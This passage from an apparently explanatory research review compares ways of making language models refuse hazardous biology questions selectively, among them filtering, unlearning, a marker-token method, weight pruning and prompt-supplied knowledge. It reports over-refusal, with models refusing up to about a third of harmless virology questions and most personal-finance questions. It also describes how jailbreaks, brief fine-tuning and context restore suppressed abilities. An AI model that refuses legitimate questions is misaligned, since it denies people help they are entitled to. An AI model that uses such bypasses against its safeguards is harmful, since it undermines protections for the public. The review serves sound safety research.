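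The experiment therefore provides little evidence about refusal selectivity. Measuring it would require pairs of harmless and hazardous medical questions, such as how much of a painkiller is safe to take and how much would kill someone. A model trained with token removal has probably never been trained on the drug's name in a medical context, so it would have little basis for treating the two questions differently.

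The refusals also contained no warning. Claude Sonnet 4 checked only whether the model refused, and the training examples were single sentences. A model that had lost its knowledge of botulism could learn from them to decline a question about a swollen tin of food, but could hardly learn to tell the person to throw the tin away. These refusals are probably blind in Lee and colleagues' grid.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge part of this problem. They write that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several forget domains and is hard to get right for dual-use information, where the developer cares about how the model behaves as well as what it knows. They still consider it the safer option while post-training safeguards are so easy to break. They also suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. A virologist could get answers from the unfiltered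 model, but a member of the public with an innocent question would still get a refusal.

A model may need to know more about a subject to refuse some questions within it while answering others. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) teaches a model this knowledge, training it both to predict the hazardous answer to a question and to refuse the question.

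## Does knowing more about a danger make refusals more precise?

Filtering, unlearning and refusal training all try to prevent a model from using dangerous knowledge, and all tend to affect related harmless knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase*, by three researchers at the South Korean company NAVER, argues that the dangerous knowledge should stay in the model, because a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the answer it is withholding. The researchers tested this mainly on biology, where dangerous and harmless questions use much the same words.

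### A model that keeps the knowledge

The method relies on a marker, a special token that initially means nothing to the model. The researchers gave a finished model further pretraining on documents about hazardous biology, placing the marker before the roughly 40% of sentences that a scoring program rated most hazardous. They then trained the model on questions from the same documents, teaching it to give the hazardous answer when the marker preceded the answer and to refuse the same question when the marker was absent.

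In ordinary use, the provider never inserts the marker, so the model refuses. The researchers mainly used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights. When they supplied the marker, the model answered 80.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, about the same as the original model's 79.2%. Without the marker, it refused 86.3% of them. Users could not unlock the answers by typing the marker into a question, because it works only at the start of the model's reply.

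This method lets the provider turn suppression on or off. Anyone with a copy of the weights could do the same, so it only suits models that a company runs on its own computers.

For comparison, the researchers trained another version on the same refusals and ordinary examples but without the marked answers, which is plain refusal training. They also tested the unlearning methods RMU and NPO.

### How selective were the refusals?

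The table gives results for questions the models had to answer in their own words. The hazardous questions come from WMDP and the harmless ones from the virology part of MMLU. A response counts as actionable if at least one of three judge models found details, such as procedures or quantities, that could contribute to a biological hazard.

| Model | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: wrong | Hazardous: actionable | Virology: refused | Virology: correct |
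|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5% | 56.7% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Marker method | 87.9% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Refusal training alone | 94.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 91.2% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 24.7% |
| NPO | 0.0% | 97.5% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

*Mark, Don't Erase* turns refusal selectivity into a number:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions ÷ refusal rate on hazardous questions)

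A model that refuses hazardous and non-hazardous questions equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. The marker method scores 0.66 (1 − 30.1/87.9), and refusal training alone scores 0.49 (1 − 48.2/94.7).

The formula is unreliable for models that rarely refuse. RMU refused 0.4% of the hazardous questions and none of the harmless ones, which gives it a perfect score of 1. The original model also scores 1, and NPO has no score because it never refused. Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless questions from the rate on hazardous ones gives a more sensible ranking, with 57.8 percentage points for the marker method, 46.5 for refusal training and 0.4 for RMU.

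The researchers' main score has a different weakness, which is that it treats a wrong answer to a hazardous question as being as safe as a refusal. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of hazardous accuracy a method removes and the share of virology accuracy it preserves, so it is low if either share is low. The marker method scores 0.87. Refusal training scores 0.760 and RMU 0.759, although refusal training refuses nearly every hazardous question and RMU refuses almost none.

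The actionable responses give reason to doubt that. On the 142 questions whose correct answers at least two judges considered actionable, the judges flagged 38.7% of RMU's responses, compared with 8.5% for the marker method and 2.8% for refusal training. But the judges didn't see the correct answers, so they were assessing the kind of detail in a response, not whether it was true. On the same questions, they flagged 88.7% of the original model's responses, only 25.4% of which were correct. A false procedure may be useless to an attacker but could still mislead a student or a laboratory worker.

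The marker method has a fairly small advantage over refusal training in these figures. Each method had one training run. Of the 166 virology questions, the model trained with the marker method refused 50 and answered 49 correctly, while the model given refusal training refused 80 and answered 36 correctly. The marker method also let through about twice as many actionable responses. A chatbot that refuses almost a third of harmless virology questions would still frustrate plenty of students.

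The multiple-choice tests covered five models with three runs each, and the marker method had the highest combined score on all five. Scores for refusal training varied widely. On the main model they averaged 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.35, but the average was 0.64 in a separate comparison in the same paper. On Phi-4, another model with 14 billion weights, refusal training averaged 0.76 and the marker method averaged 0.79. Some of the marker method's lead therefore comes from being more consistent.

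The refusals are not very informative. One printed example, "I cannot select an answer for this question about biological threats," gives a broad category of danger but not what makes the question dangerous. In the open-ended version, the researchers trained the model on five stock refusals. A model can evidently have a great deal of knowledge about a hazard and still give something close to a blind refusal, if its training rewards that.

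### Why learning the answer might help

A model that judges questions only by their wording will probably treat a question about diluting bleach like one about mixing it with ammonia. It can easily tell the two apart if it begins to work out the answers.

The researchers think something similar happens in their model. To give the hazardous answer when the marker is present, the model must represent that answer internally, and it learns to refuse from the same representation. It can then base its refusals on what it would otherwise have written.

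The researchers looked for signs of this in the main model's activations just before it answered each multiple-choice question. The direction along which the activations varied most ran almost exactly from typical virology questions to typical WMDP questions, so they could place every question on a line from harmless to hazardous. The two groups overlapped considerably, with about 43% of the virology questions falling inside the region that held 90% of the WMDP questions.

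After refusal training alone, whether the model refused a question depended almost entirely on the question's position on the line. The model was equally likely to refuse virology and WMDP questions at the same position, and it refused 97 of the 166 virology questions. After training with the marker, it refused only 33 of them. In the most hazardous part of the line, it refused up to 100% of WMDP questions but only about a third of the virology questions next to them. The model was evidently using information beyond a question's position.

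That information needn't be the answer, because a model could learn to recognise the style of WMDP questions. WMDP and MMLU are separate tests by different writers, and the refusal examples came from documents that WMDP's developers had collected. WMDP's questions are also only proxies for dangerous ones, so separating "hazardous" from "harmless" questions here is partly a matter of telling the two tests apart.

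The lower refusal rates may also have a simpler explanation. The marker method included 2,000 examples of answering biology questions, and refusal training included none. The extra practice might have made the model less inclined to refuse any biology question. To rule this out, the researchers needed to keep the number of answers the same and change only how much the model learned from them.

### The randomised test

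They did this by making some of the answers wrong. They ran the question training 25 times, each time starting from the same copy of Qwen2.5-14B, which had finished its marked pretraining. They set the share of correct answers among the marked examples at one of five levels, from 30% to 100%, with five runs at each, and kept the refusals, the ordinary examples and the training settings the same.

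For each run, the researchers measured how many WMDP questions the model answered correctly with the marker present, and how selective its refusals were without it. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively. The rank correlation across 24 runs was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the two measures rank the runs identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. This is a moderate correlation, accounting for roughly 30% of the variation in the rankings. If knowledge and selectivity were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

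The researchers excluded one run because they required the model to refuse more than 10% of hazardous questions and fewer than 50% of virology questions. The lower limit is sensible because the selectivity formula means little for a model that rarely refuses. The upper limit is harder to justify because it could remove the unselective runs that the test is about. Excluding only one run probably had little effect, though.

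A second version, with 15 runs, used answers of several sentences. The rank correlation between retained knowledge and selectivity was 0.68, and the correlation between selectivity and the share of correct answers the researchers had assigned was 0.52. The lower figure is better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled the assigned share. The knowledge a run ended up with was itself a result of the training, so a run that went well for some unrelated reason could have scored higher on both knowledge and selectivity. The 0.52 correlation only just meets the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.045). For the main multiple-choice test, the paper gives only the correlation with retained knowledge.

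The researchers also measured knowledge only with the marker present, so a high score shows both that the model knew the facts and that the marker worked well as a switch. In runs where the model learned more precisely when to answer, it might also have learned more precisely when to refuse, regardless of how much it knew about biology.

In the 30% condition, the model learned from 1,400 wrong answers to biology questions. Ye and colleagues found that inconsistent falsehoods can damage a model's other knowledge, so the poor selectivity of these runs might reflect confusion rather than ignorance. All the models also started from one that could answer most of WMDP, so the test can't show how a model would behave if it had never read about the subject.

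A program identified refusals by searching for 16 stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "cannot provide". This method is reasonable for models trained on a few standard refusals, but it would miss a refusal phrased in unusual words and would count an answer that began with an apology as a refusal. The randomised test also used only one model. It is still the most direct evidence that knowledge of a danger improves refusals, and it is strong enough to take seriously, though not conclusive.

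### Other ways to make refusals precise

Over-refusal also has causes that have little to do with what a model knows. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to harmless wording in the harmful requests that developers use for safety training. The model learns to refuse requests containing that wording, even innocent questions. The paper proposes extracting the harmless parts of those requests and writing ordinary questions around them. Training on 248 such examples reduced over-refusal more than training on about 22,000 general instructions did.

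*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) likewise found that refusal training spreads to prompts that resemble the harmful ones. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the probability of refusing a normal prompt rose to about 10% during the early and middle parts of training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that stock statements of refusal, as distinct from explanations of why the model won't help, contribute significantly to mistaken refusals. The marker method and its refusal-training baseline both used stock refusals, which may help explain why both refused so many virology questions but can't explain the difference between them.

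López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that training examples matter. In *Safety for Whom?*, they wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other questions about politics. When they trained only on refusals, the version with the fewest unsafe responses also refused 74% of 250 safe prompts from a standard test of over-refusal, up from 2% before training.

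They then added pairs of prompts on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer. On 1,539 new pairs, mistaken refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. Selectivity, calculated with the formula in *Mark, Don't Erase*, rose from 0.64 to 0.95. The researchers caution that their training sets weren't perfectly matched, and a score for politics isn't directly comparable with one for biology. But the improvement is large, and nothing suggests the model had learned more about politics.

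In the biology experiment, neither the marker method nor refusal training included any harmless virology. The ordinary examples were general conversation, common-sense questions and school-level science. When the NAVER researchers applied their method to cybersecurity, they added nearly 3,000 harmless questions about computer security because the model would otherwise have been prone to over-refusal. Keeping the hazardous knowledge was evidently not enough to prevent this. The biology experiment did not test refusal training with harmless virology questions included. If that training matched the marker method, a developer could get precise refusals without also teaching the model the hazardous answers.

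López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse more selectively without knowing more. But their model could already understand both prompts in a pair, and paired examples may work only for a model that knows enough to see how the two differ. The experiment therefore doesn't show that knowledge is unnecessary.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The results so far seem to conflict. In the table, "less" refers to whatever the researchers reduced.

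| Study | What some models had less of | What the models had to do | Effect of having less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Toxic text | Recognise toxic text | Worse |
| Maini and colleagues | Harmful text of many kinds | Refuse harmful requests | Somewhat worse |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical words | Refuse every health question | Better, if the filter replaced medical words with blanks |
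| *Mark, Don't Erase* | Correct answers about hazardous biology | Refuse hazardous biology and answer harmless virology | Worse |

Before the last two studies appeared, O'Brien and colleagues proposed an explanation that distinguishes propensities from knowledge. A propensity, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise information. A model can produce an insult from common words, so removing abusive text won't make it incapable of abuse, and it may need to understand abuse to avoid it. But a scientific fact is precise and comes from a few documents. Without those documents, the model can't state the fact, whether or not it understands why it shouldn't.

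This fits the toxicity experiments, and O'Brien and colleagues found some further support when they tested Maini and colleagues' models. The versions trained on filtered text were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour than the unfiltered ones. Tice and colleagues found something similar for another propensity. In models trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI, filtering out discussion of misbehaving AI brought only marginal benefits, which largely disappeared after post-training.

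In *Filtering vs finetuning*, Wu predicted that filtering would become less effective as models improved, because a better model could work out how to write a racist essay without having read one. So far, the opposite has happened for facts, as filtering had more effect on larger models in Rathi and Radford's experiments. But Wu was writing about racism, which is a propensity in O'Brien and colleagues' sense, and the prediction may still prove right for propensities.

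O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis explains why filtering stops a model from *revealing* facts. It probably holds for that, but it doesn't predict much about refusals, which they didn't test. Choosing which questions to refuse is a separate task, and it has more in common with a propensity even when the questions are about science. A filtered model could be very unlikely to reveal dangerous facts and still be bad at choosing which questions to refuse. So *Mark, Don't Erase* doesn't contradict the hypothesis, even though it concerns scientific facts and favours knowledge.

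Rathi and Radford's explanation, that a model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar, addresses refusals and is compatible with the biology results. The marker model was trained on text about both hazardous and harmless biology, so it couldn't use familiarity to tell them apart and had to use something else.

Their explanation fits the document filtering results less well. The model trained on data with whole pages removed had still seen many medical words, which could explain why it was slow to refuse health questions. But it also refused many ordinary requests, whose words should have been as familiar to it as to any other model.

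The disagreement may therefore depend less on whether the subject is a fact or a propensity than on which questions the model must refuse. If it must refuse every question on a subject it hasn't learned, such as medicine, it can use unfamiliarity as a signal, so ignorance can help. But if it must refuse only some questions within a subject, it needs another way to tell them apart, such as knowing the answers or having learned from well-chosen examples. This explanation fits all four rows of the table, but four results are easy to fit after the fact. The studies used different models, subjects and training methods, and none changed which questions the model had to refuse while keeping everything else the same.

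### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text covered a subject. It would apply three versions of post-training separately to each model. The first would teach the model to refuse the whole subject. The second would teach it to refuse only the hazardous part, with no harmless examples from the same subject. The third would add harmless questions closely matched to the hazardous ones.

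The table shows the result we would expect under each explanation. These predictions extend the explanations beyond what the researchers tested, and O'Brien and colleagues made no claim about refusals.

| Explanation | Refuse the whole subject | Refuse the hazardous part | Refuse the hazardous part, with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding doesn't matter for facts | No difference | No difference | No difference |
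| Refusal depends on unfamiliarity | Filtered model does better | Filtered model does worse | Filtered model does worse |
| Knowing the answer sharpens refusals | Filtered model does no better | Filtered model does worse | Filtered model does worse |
| Training examples matter most | No difference | Both over-refuse | Both are selective |

The last column matters most to a developer. If matched examples made the filtered model as selective as the unfiltered one, the developer could remove the knowledge and still get precise refusals. Otherwise, removing the knowledge would make refusals less precise in a way that better post-training couldn't fix.

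Medicine would be a suitable subject, because researchers could write the matched questions without involving weapons. For a first test in biology, they could use the filtered and unfiltered models released by O'Brien and colleagues, though these would first need training as chatbots. The difference in knowledge between the models may also be too small, because even the unfiltered model did little better on WMDP's biology questions than a simple guessing strategy.

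The researchers would need to compare the models at the same rate of correct refusals, because a model that refuses fewer requests of every kind can look more selective than it is. They could also restore different amounts of the missing text to the filtered model. Unlike the randomised test, this would vary the model's knowledge without teaching it falsehoods.

Refusal rates alone wouldn't show why the filtered model refused. Son and colleagues conclude that refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety begin with a shared commitment to decline and then diverge inside the model. Measurements like theirs could show whether a filtered model trained to refuse dangerous questions does so because the questions are dangerous or only because the content is unfamiliar. Their tests used matched single questions, so researchers would first have to check that the distinction holds in less controlled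 conversations.

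## Can a model recognise harm without being able to produce it?

Most of the methods described so far change what a model knows or when it refuses. A developer could instead leave the knowledge in place and remove only the model's ability to write harmful replies. This would work if recognising harm, refusing and producing harmful text depend on different parts of the model. The model could then still warn people, refuse selectively and judge other people's text.

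### Recognising harm and refusing to help

Zhao, Huang and colleagues reported in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that models represent harmfulness along a different direction in their activations from the one that controls whether they refuse. Researchers had already found the refusal direction, and many had assumed that it also represented harmfulness. Steering models along the harmfulness direction made them treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their judgment of whether the instruction was harmful.

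A model can therefore refuse a request it represents as harmless, which may explain some over-refusal, or comply with one it represents as harmful. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal representation of harmfulness hardly changed. When used to filter unsafe requests, that representation did at least as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, which was trained specifically for that task.

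This separation is useful for a filter but bad for a chatbot, which should refuse *because* it has recognised a danger. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the two directions are separable, and proposes further training to tie them together so that the model is harder to jailbreak.

Lee and colleagues tested the link between recognition and refusal in the other direction, by removing the signs of recognition and checking whether the model still refused. They paired each question with an image so that the two were harmless separately but dangerous together. In one pair, a user says they are tired and would like to lie down somewhere beautiful, and the picture shows a railway track. The model has to infer the hazard, as it would with a question about a freshly bleached floor.

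The researchers applied nine standard methods for finding directions that separate the dangerous pairs from harmless variants. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, every method scored at least 0.80 on a safety-trained version of the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and several scored 1.00. The researchers then deleted each set of directions while the model wrote its answers. Without any deletion, 76% of its responses to 80 dangerous pairs were safe. Deleting the directions found by five of the methods lowered that rate by only 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points, less than the 10.5 points lost when random directions were deleted. Most of the deletions that had a large effect also turned much of the output into nonsense.

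The experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a direction in a model's activations can be an excellent sign of danger and still have almost no influence on whether the model refuses. A successful probe therefore isn't enough to show that a model refuses for the right reason. Their conclusion that recognition and refusal are causally decoupled is a little too strong, because the model may represent the same danger in several places or in a form that these methods miss.

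Something similar may happen in ordinary conversation. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four large models, since superseded, to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then made the same requests in new conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behaviour correctly 96% of the time. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and compliance only three times. Errors were most common on requests labelled "likely harmful", and Gondil suggests that the models recognised the harm but had a higher threshold for refusing than they predicted. But predicting a refusal isn't the same as recognising a danger, and GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted refusal about as often as it wrongly predicted compliance.

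### Removing the ability to write harmful replies

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) directly tested models' ability to produce harmful content. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion weights, all trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

They first collected harmful replies from a jailbroken copy of each model. For every weight, they estimated how much harder it would be for the model to produce those replies if that weight were zero. They then set the most important weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This changed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

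The researchers then tried several kinds of jailbreak and scored the replies from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, counting both willingness to help and useful detail. Scores fell sharply in most tests, partly because the models refused more often. Scores also fell when the researchers had disabled refusal, and the altered models then often repeated words or characters in a loop instead of giving a usable answer.

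Weights identified from one kind of harm also mattered for others. When the researchers used only malware requests to choose the weights, the model became much worse at producing hate speech and instructions for physical harm. This suggests that the weights support compliance with harmful requests in general, rather than knowledge of any one subject.

The separation seems to come from safety training. The researchers could cut the harmfulness score of the instruction-trained Llama by 92% while losing at most five points on a trivia test. Under the same limit, they could cut the score of the version with only pretraining by 48%. They also tested Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. When they disabled refusal and allowed a loss of up to ten points, they could cut harmfulness by 39% after the model had learned from example answers, and by 94% after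 preference training. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the later copy had also had more training of every kind.

### What the altered models could still recognise

Orgad and colleagues asked the models whether requests were harmful, yes or no. In a separate test, they asked the models to explain why a request was harmful, and another language model graded each explanation from 1 to 5. The altered models often refused even these questions, so the researchers supplied the opening words of each answer to test what the models could do once they had started. The first five rows of the table, except for the trivia score, come from tests with that help. The last two rows show how often the models refused without it.

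| Measure | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
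| Refused to give a yes-or-no verdict | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |
| Refused to explain the harm | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

Orgad and colleagues describe detection and explanation as largely intact. That is fair for explanation, given the help with the opening words. It is less convincing for detection in Llama, which called almost a third of harmless requests harmful. The researchers' detection score is

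detection = ½ × (share of harmful requests called harmful + share of harmless requests called harmless)

For Llama it fell from 0.985 to 0.84. The altered model still caught every harmful request, but its judgment had become less selective.

The last two rows matter most for a deployed chatbot. The altered Qwen model would usually refuse a content moderator's request for a verdict, and both models would almost never explain a danger when asked. The judgment is still in the model, but users can't get at it. Orgad and colleagues attribute this to refusal acting as a gate in front of the other abilities, and a developer would have to repair that gate before the altered model could warn anyone.

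The models also became more cautious about harmless questions. Llama refused 70% of ordinary personal finance questions outright, up from 2%. The Qwen models seldom refused these questions, but the 14-billion-parameter version began to apologise before helping in 73% of its answers.

The researchers also tried to remove detection alone. In Llama, they couldn't do this without wrecking the model's general use of language. The altered Qwen model answered "no" for 99% of harmful requests when asked whether they were harmful, yet still refused 81% of them when asked to carry them out. The change may simply have stopped the model from answering "yes", without removing its ability to recognise harm. Its average on a group of general tests, some of which use yes-or-no questions, also fell from 0.66 to 0.51, and it could still explain the harm well when given the opening words, scoring 4.5.

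### Does the separation extend to dangerous facts?

A model that can't write a hateful message can still explain why hate is harmful. Recognising the harm is harder to separate from producing it in the case of bleach and ammonia, because a warning not to mix them contains the dangerous fact. Orgad and colleagues graded explanations for accuracy, coverage and clarity, but not for whether they contained information useful to an attacker.

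The researchers also tested whether their method could isolate factual knowledge, by targeting the weights most important for answering trivia questions. It could not, because as the model lost facts, its ability to write harmful replies declined roughly in proportion. Removing its ability to write harmful replies, by contrast, had removed few facts. A developer probably could not use this method to delete one body of knowledge and leave the rest of the model intact.

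The altered models also kept most of their dangerous knowledge. After training on just 30 harmful examples, they largely regained the ability to write harmful replies, though some of these replies had the right format but little useful content. Even harmless training weakened the safeguard. After the researchers trained the original and altered versions of the largest Qwen model on the same ordinary instruction data, the altered version's harmfulness score was only 32% lower than the original's.

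The method is therefore closer to suppression than to unlearning. It might suit a company that keeps its weights private and wants a model that understands abuse but doesn't write it. The main tests covered adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, complying with such requests is largely a propensity. None of the experiments tested detailed knowledge of biological weapons.

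### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model could also call a request harmful without understanding what is wrong with it. Orgad and colleagues give five explanations that seem to show this. An altered Qwen model's objection to a request for help with a cyberattack was that the attack would be expensive and time-consuming. Its objection to a request for a message encouraging self-harm was a supposed typing error in the request. In the other three explanations, the objections were to ambiguous words, unclear wording, and spelling and grammar.

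These answers come from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from which the researchers had removed *refusal*, not from the models that had lost the ability to write harmful replies. To remove refusal, they used an older method that deleted about 2,600 times as many weights as their own. They chose the examples to illustrate a problem and don't say how often it occurred. The model's explanations scored an average of 2.4 out of 5, compared with 5.0 for the original model, so poor explanations were probably common. But the score combines accuracy, coverage and clarity, and the original model had help with its opening words.

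The model hadn't reached the right verdict in these cases either, because the prompt told it that each request was harmful and asked only for the reason. When the researchers asked the same model to classify requests, it labelled 18% of the harmful ones and 12% of the harmless ones as harmful. It had almost lost the ability to tell them apart, and was making up reasons for the verdict given in the prompt.

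The researchers' gentler method of removing refusal did less damage to Qwen, which then called 63% of harmful requests harmful and scored 3.7 for its explanations, partly because it tended to carry out the request instead of explaining the danger. So removing the ability to produce harmful content damaged recognition less than removing refusal did. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to comply barely affects its internal representation of harm. The two findings may be compatible, because Orgad and colleagues measured what the model wrote, and a model could still represent the harm but be unable to put it into words.

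Lee and colleagues give a better example of a right verdict with a doubtful reason, this time from an undamaged model. The picture showed an aircraft's landing gear, and the user said they had secured a seat there and wanted a more enjoyable flight. The danger is presumably that the user will try to travel in the wheel compartment. The model declined because the request involved "accessing or tampering with aircraft components", then recommended premium seating. The automatic judge marked the response as safe, although the model never told the user that the journey could kill them.

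That judge had a description of the hazard and checked mainly whether the response contradicted it, so even a bare refusal could pass. Lee and colleagues designed their recognition and refusal grid to catch such cases. But they used it only for requests whose text was openly harmful, and they report only genuine refusals. The remaining responses could be blind refusals, informed compliance or deflections. The study therefore defines blind refusal well but doesn't measure how common it is.

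### Saying "I won't" instead of "I don't know"

A model can also be right to decline but give the wrong reason. If a model with no knowledge of household chemistry says that it can't help with dangerous requests, the user may think that it knows the answer and suspects them of something. It is probably worse for a model that knows about a dangerous gas to say "I don't know", because the user isn't warned and may decide to take the risk.

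Son and colleagues give some idea of how these mistakes could arise. They split the shift in activations behind each type of refusal into a shared part and a part specific to that type. At the layer where the two shifts agreed most, the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, where the whole shift has length 1. This sounds like near-total overlap, but it follows directly from the similarity s between the shifts:

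shared part = √((1 + s) / 2)

Two unrelated shifts (s = 0) would still score 0.71, so a separate test with probes is more informative. A probe using the shared part beat its chance baseline by about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one using the specific part beat its baseline by only about 0.11. So the two types of refusal have a lot in common, with a smaller but real difference.

The difference showed up mainly in the last layers. When the researchers translated the final directions into words, the shared direction gave general refusal words such as "sorry" and "regret". The direction separating the two types of refusal gave words such as "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side, and "based" and "presently" on the knowledge side. This is the main evidence for their view that a model commits to refusing before it specifies the reason. The timing is less certain than the overlap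 between the two types, because activations tend to grow larger in later layers and the main measurement didn't correct for this. The researchers' probes had also found differences between the types from the early layers onwards.

If the account is broadly right, a model can decline correctly and then give the wrong reason. Training a model to refuse for safety may also affect how it refuses for lack of knowledge, and vice versa. Son and colleagues found a sign of this when they taught models both types of refusal in different orders. Models that learned safety refusals first lost a substantial amount of general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order largely avoided the problem. "I don't know" tuning that mixes admissions of ignorance with statements of unwillingness, as Gu and colleagues' did, gives a model even less basis for telling the two apart.

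Developers may be able to correct the explanation for a refusal separately. When Son and colleagues steered a model along the part specific to each type of refusal, its refusals shifted towards citing uncertainty in one case and safety in the other. They illustrate this with a single matched pair of prompts and don't report how often the steered explanation was correct.

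## What happens when the missing knowledge arrives in the prompt?

A chatbot rarely has to answer from its weights alone. Users paste in documents, and many systems search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. So even if a developer has kept a subject out of a model, the model may still be able to answer questions about it.

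Language models can sometimes work with material unlike anything in their training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe models trained on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed the models a few Python programs, then asked for new ones. The models solved some of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet. The model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the function that decodes the message.

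That answer suggests the model had some grasp of what it means to undo an operation. But models trained on the modern web did far better, and every correct program from the models without that training was either a single line or a small change to an example, so the prompt made up for only a little of what they had never learned.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models trained without dangerous biology could use that knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt. They trained the models on 500 billion tokens of filtered web text, then on 50 billion more filtered tokens with a larger share of instructions and science. The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions when they had to rate each possible answer separately.

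Filtering removed facts from the models but left most of their other abilities, including physical common sense and general knowledge outside biology. The filtered models also kept their ability to read. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on a test of supplying the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage.

For the main test, the researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested the models both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

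The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version and nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because the best answers draw on both the prompt and the weights.

The open-book version was designed to be easy, and nothing in the prompt was misleading or contradictory. A high score doesn't show that the model could combine several papers, spot an error or plan an experiment, because those tasks probably depend more on background knowledge.

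Models with circuit breaking, including filtered ones, did badly on the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking adds small sets of trainable weights at several layers of a finished model. Training preserves the model's activations on harmless text but pushes its activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the originals, so later layers can't use them. This disrupts harmful content whether it comes from the weights or from the prompt. But none of the models, whatever their safeguards, withstood further training on hazardous biology combined with a passage supplied in the prompt.

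### When unlearning damages reading

Some unlearning methods have a similar effect, often without the developer intending it. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) made two models forget facts about invented authors, then supplied those facts in the prompt and asked about them. The six methods they tested reduced scores on the smaller model, Gemma-2B, by 15.5% to 100%, with RMU reducing them almost to zero. When asked how one author drew on his native Kuwait in his writing, the RMU model repeated the syllable "den", even though the answer was in the prompt.

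This is unsurprising, because RMU disrupts the model's processing of any text on the forgotten subject. UNDIAL, a method that trains the model towards new answers without penalising the old ones, did less damage but also removed the knowledge less thoroughly.

Peng and colleagues repaired the damage by adding a third term to the usual unlearning objective:

L = E_forget[ℓ_f] + λ_r · E_retain[ℓ_r] + λ_c · E_context[ℓ_c]

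The new loss, ℓ_c, measures how far the model's answers differ from the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten fact, and λ_c sets its weight. With this loss, RMU's open-book score, which has a maximum of 1, rose from below 0.05 to 0.99 on Gemma and 0.97 on the larger model, Qwen3-8B. Across the three repaired methods, closed-book scores changed by only two or three percentage points on average. However, the training and the test used the same forgotten facts, so the repair may work less well for a whole field of science.

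Peng and colleagues were concerned with copyrighted books and personal records, which a user may be entitled to show the model. With hazardous biology, a developer might prefer to leave the damage unrepaired. Repairing it would help a safety officer check a protocol, but it would also help someone misuse it.

### Does this defeat the purpose of removing knowledge?

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that removing knowledge can't prevent harm by itself, because a user can put it back. Their term "ununlearning" covers any use of the prompt to restore knowledge that a developer has removed, or to supply knowledge that the model never had. If M is the original model and M′ is the model without the knowledge, then for a question x on the forbidden subject there may be some context for which

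M(x) ≈ M′(context + x)

One example is a model that isn't supposed to reason about tigers. In this simplified world, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer can delete "tiger" perfectly, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. If a user describes a big striped cat, under any name, the model can reason about tigers again. Similarly, a model that can answer school chemistry questions will keep some of the knowledge needed for a dangerous recipe. The argument holds even if deletion is perfect, so it applies equally to a model that was never trained on the subject.

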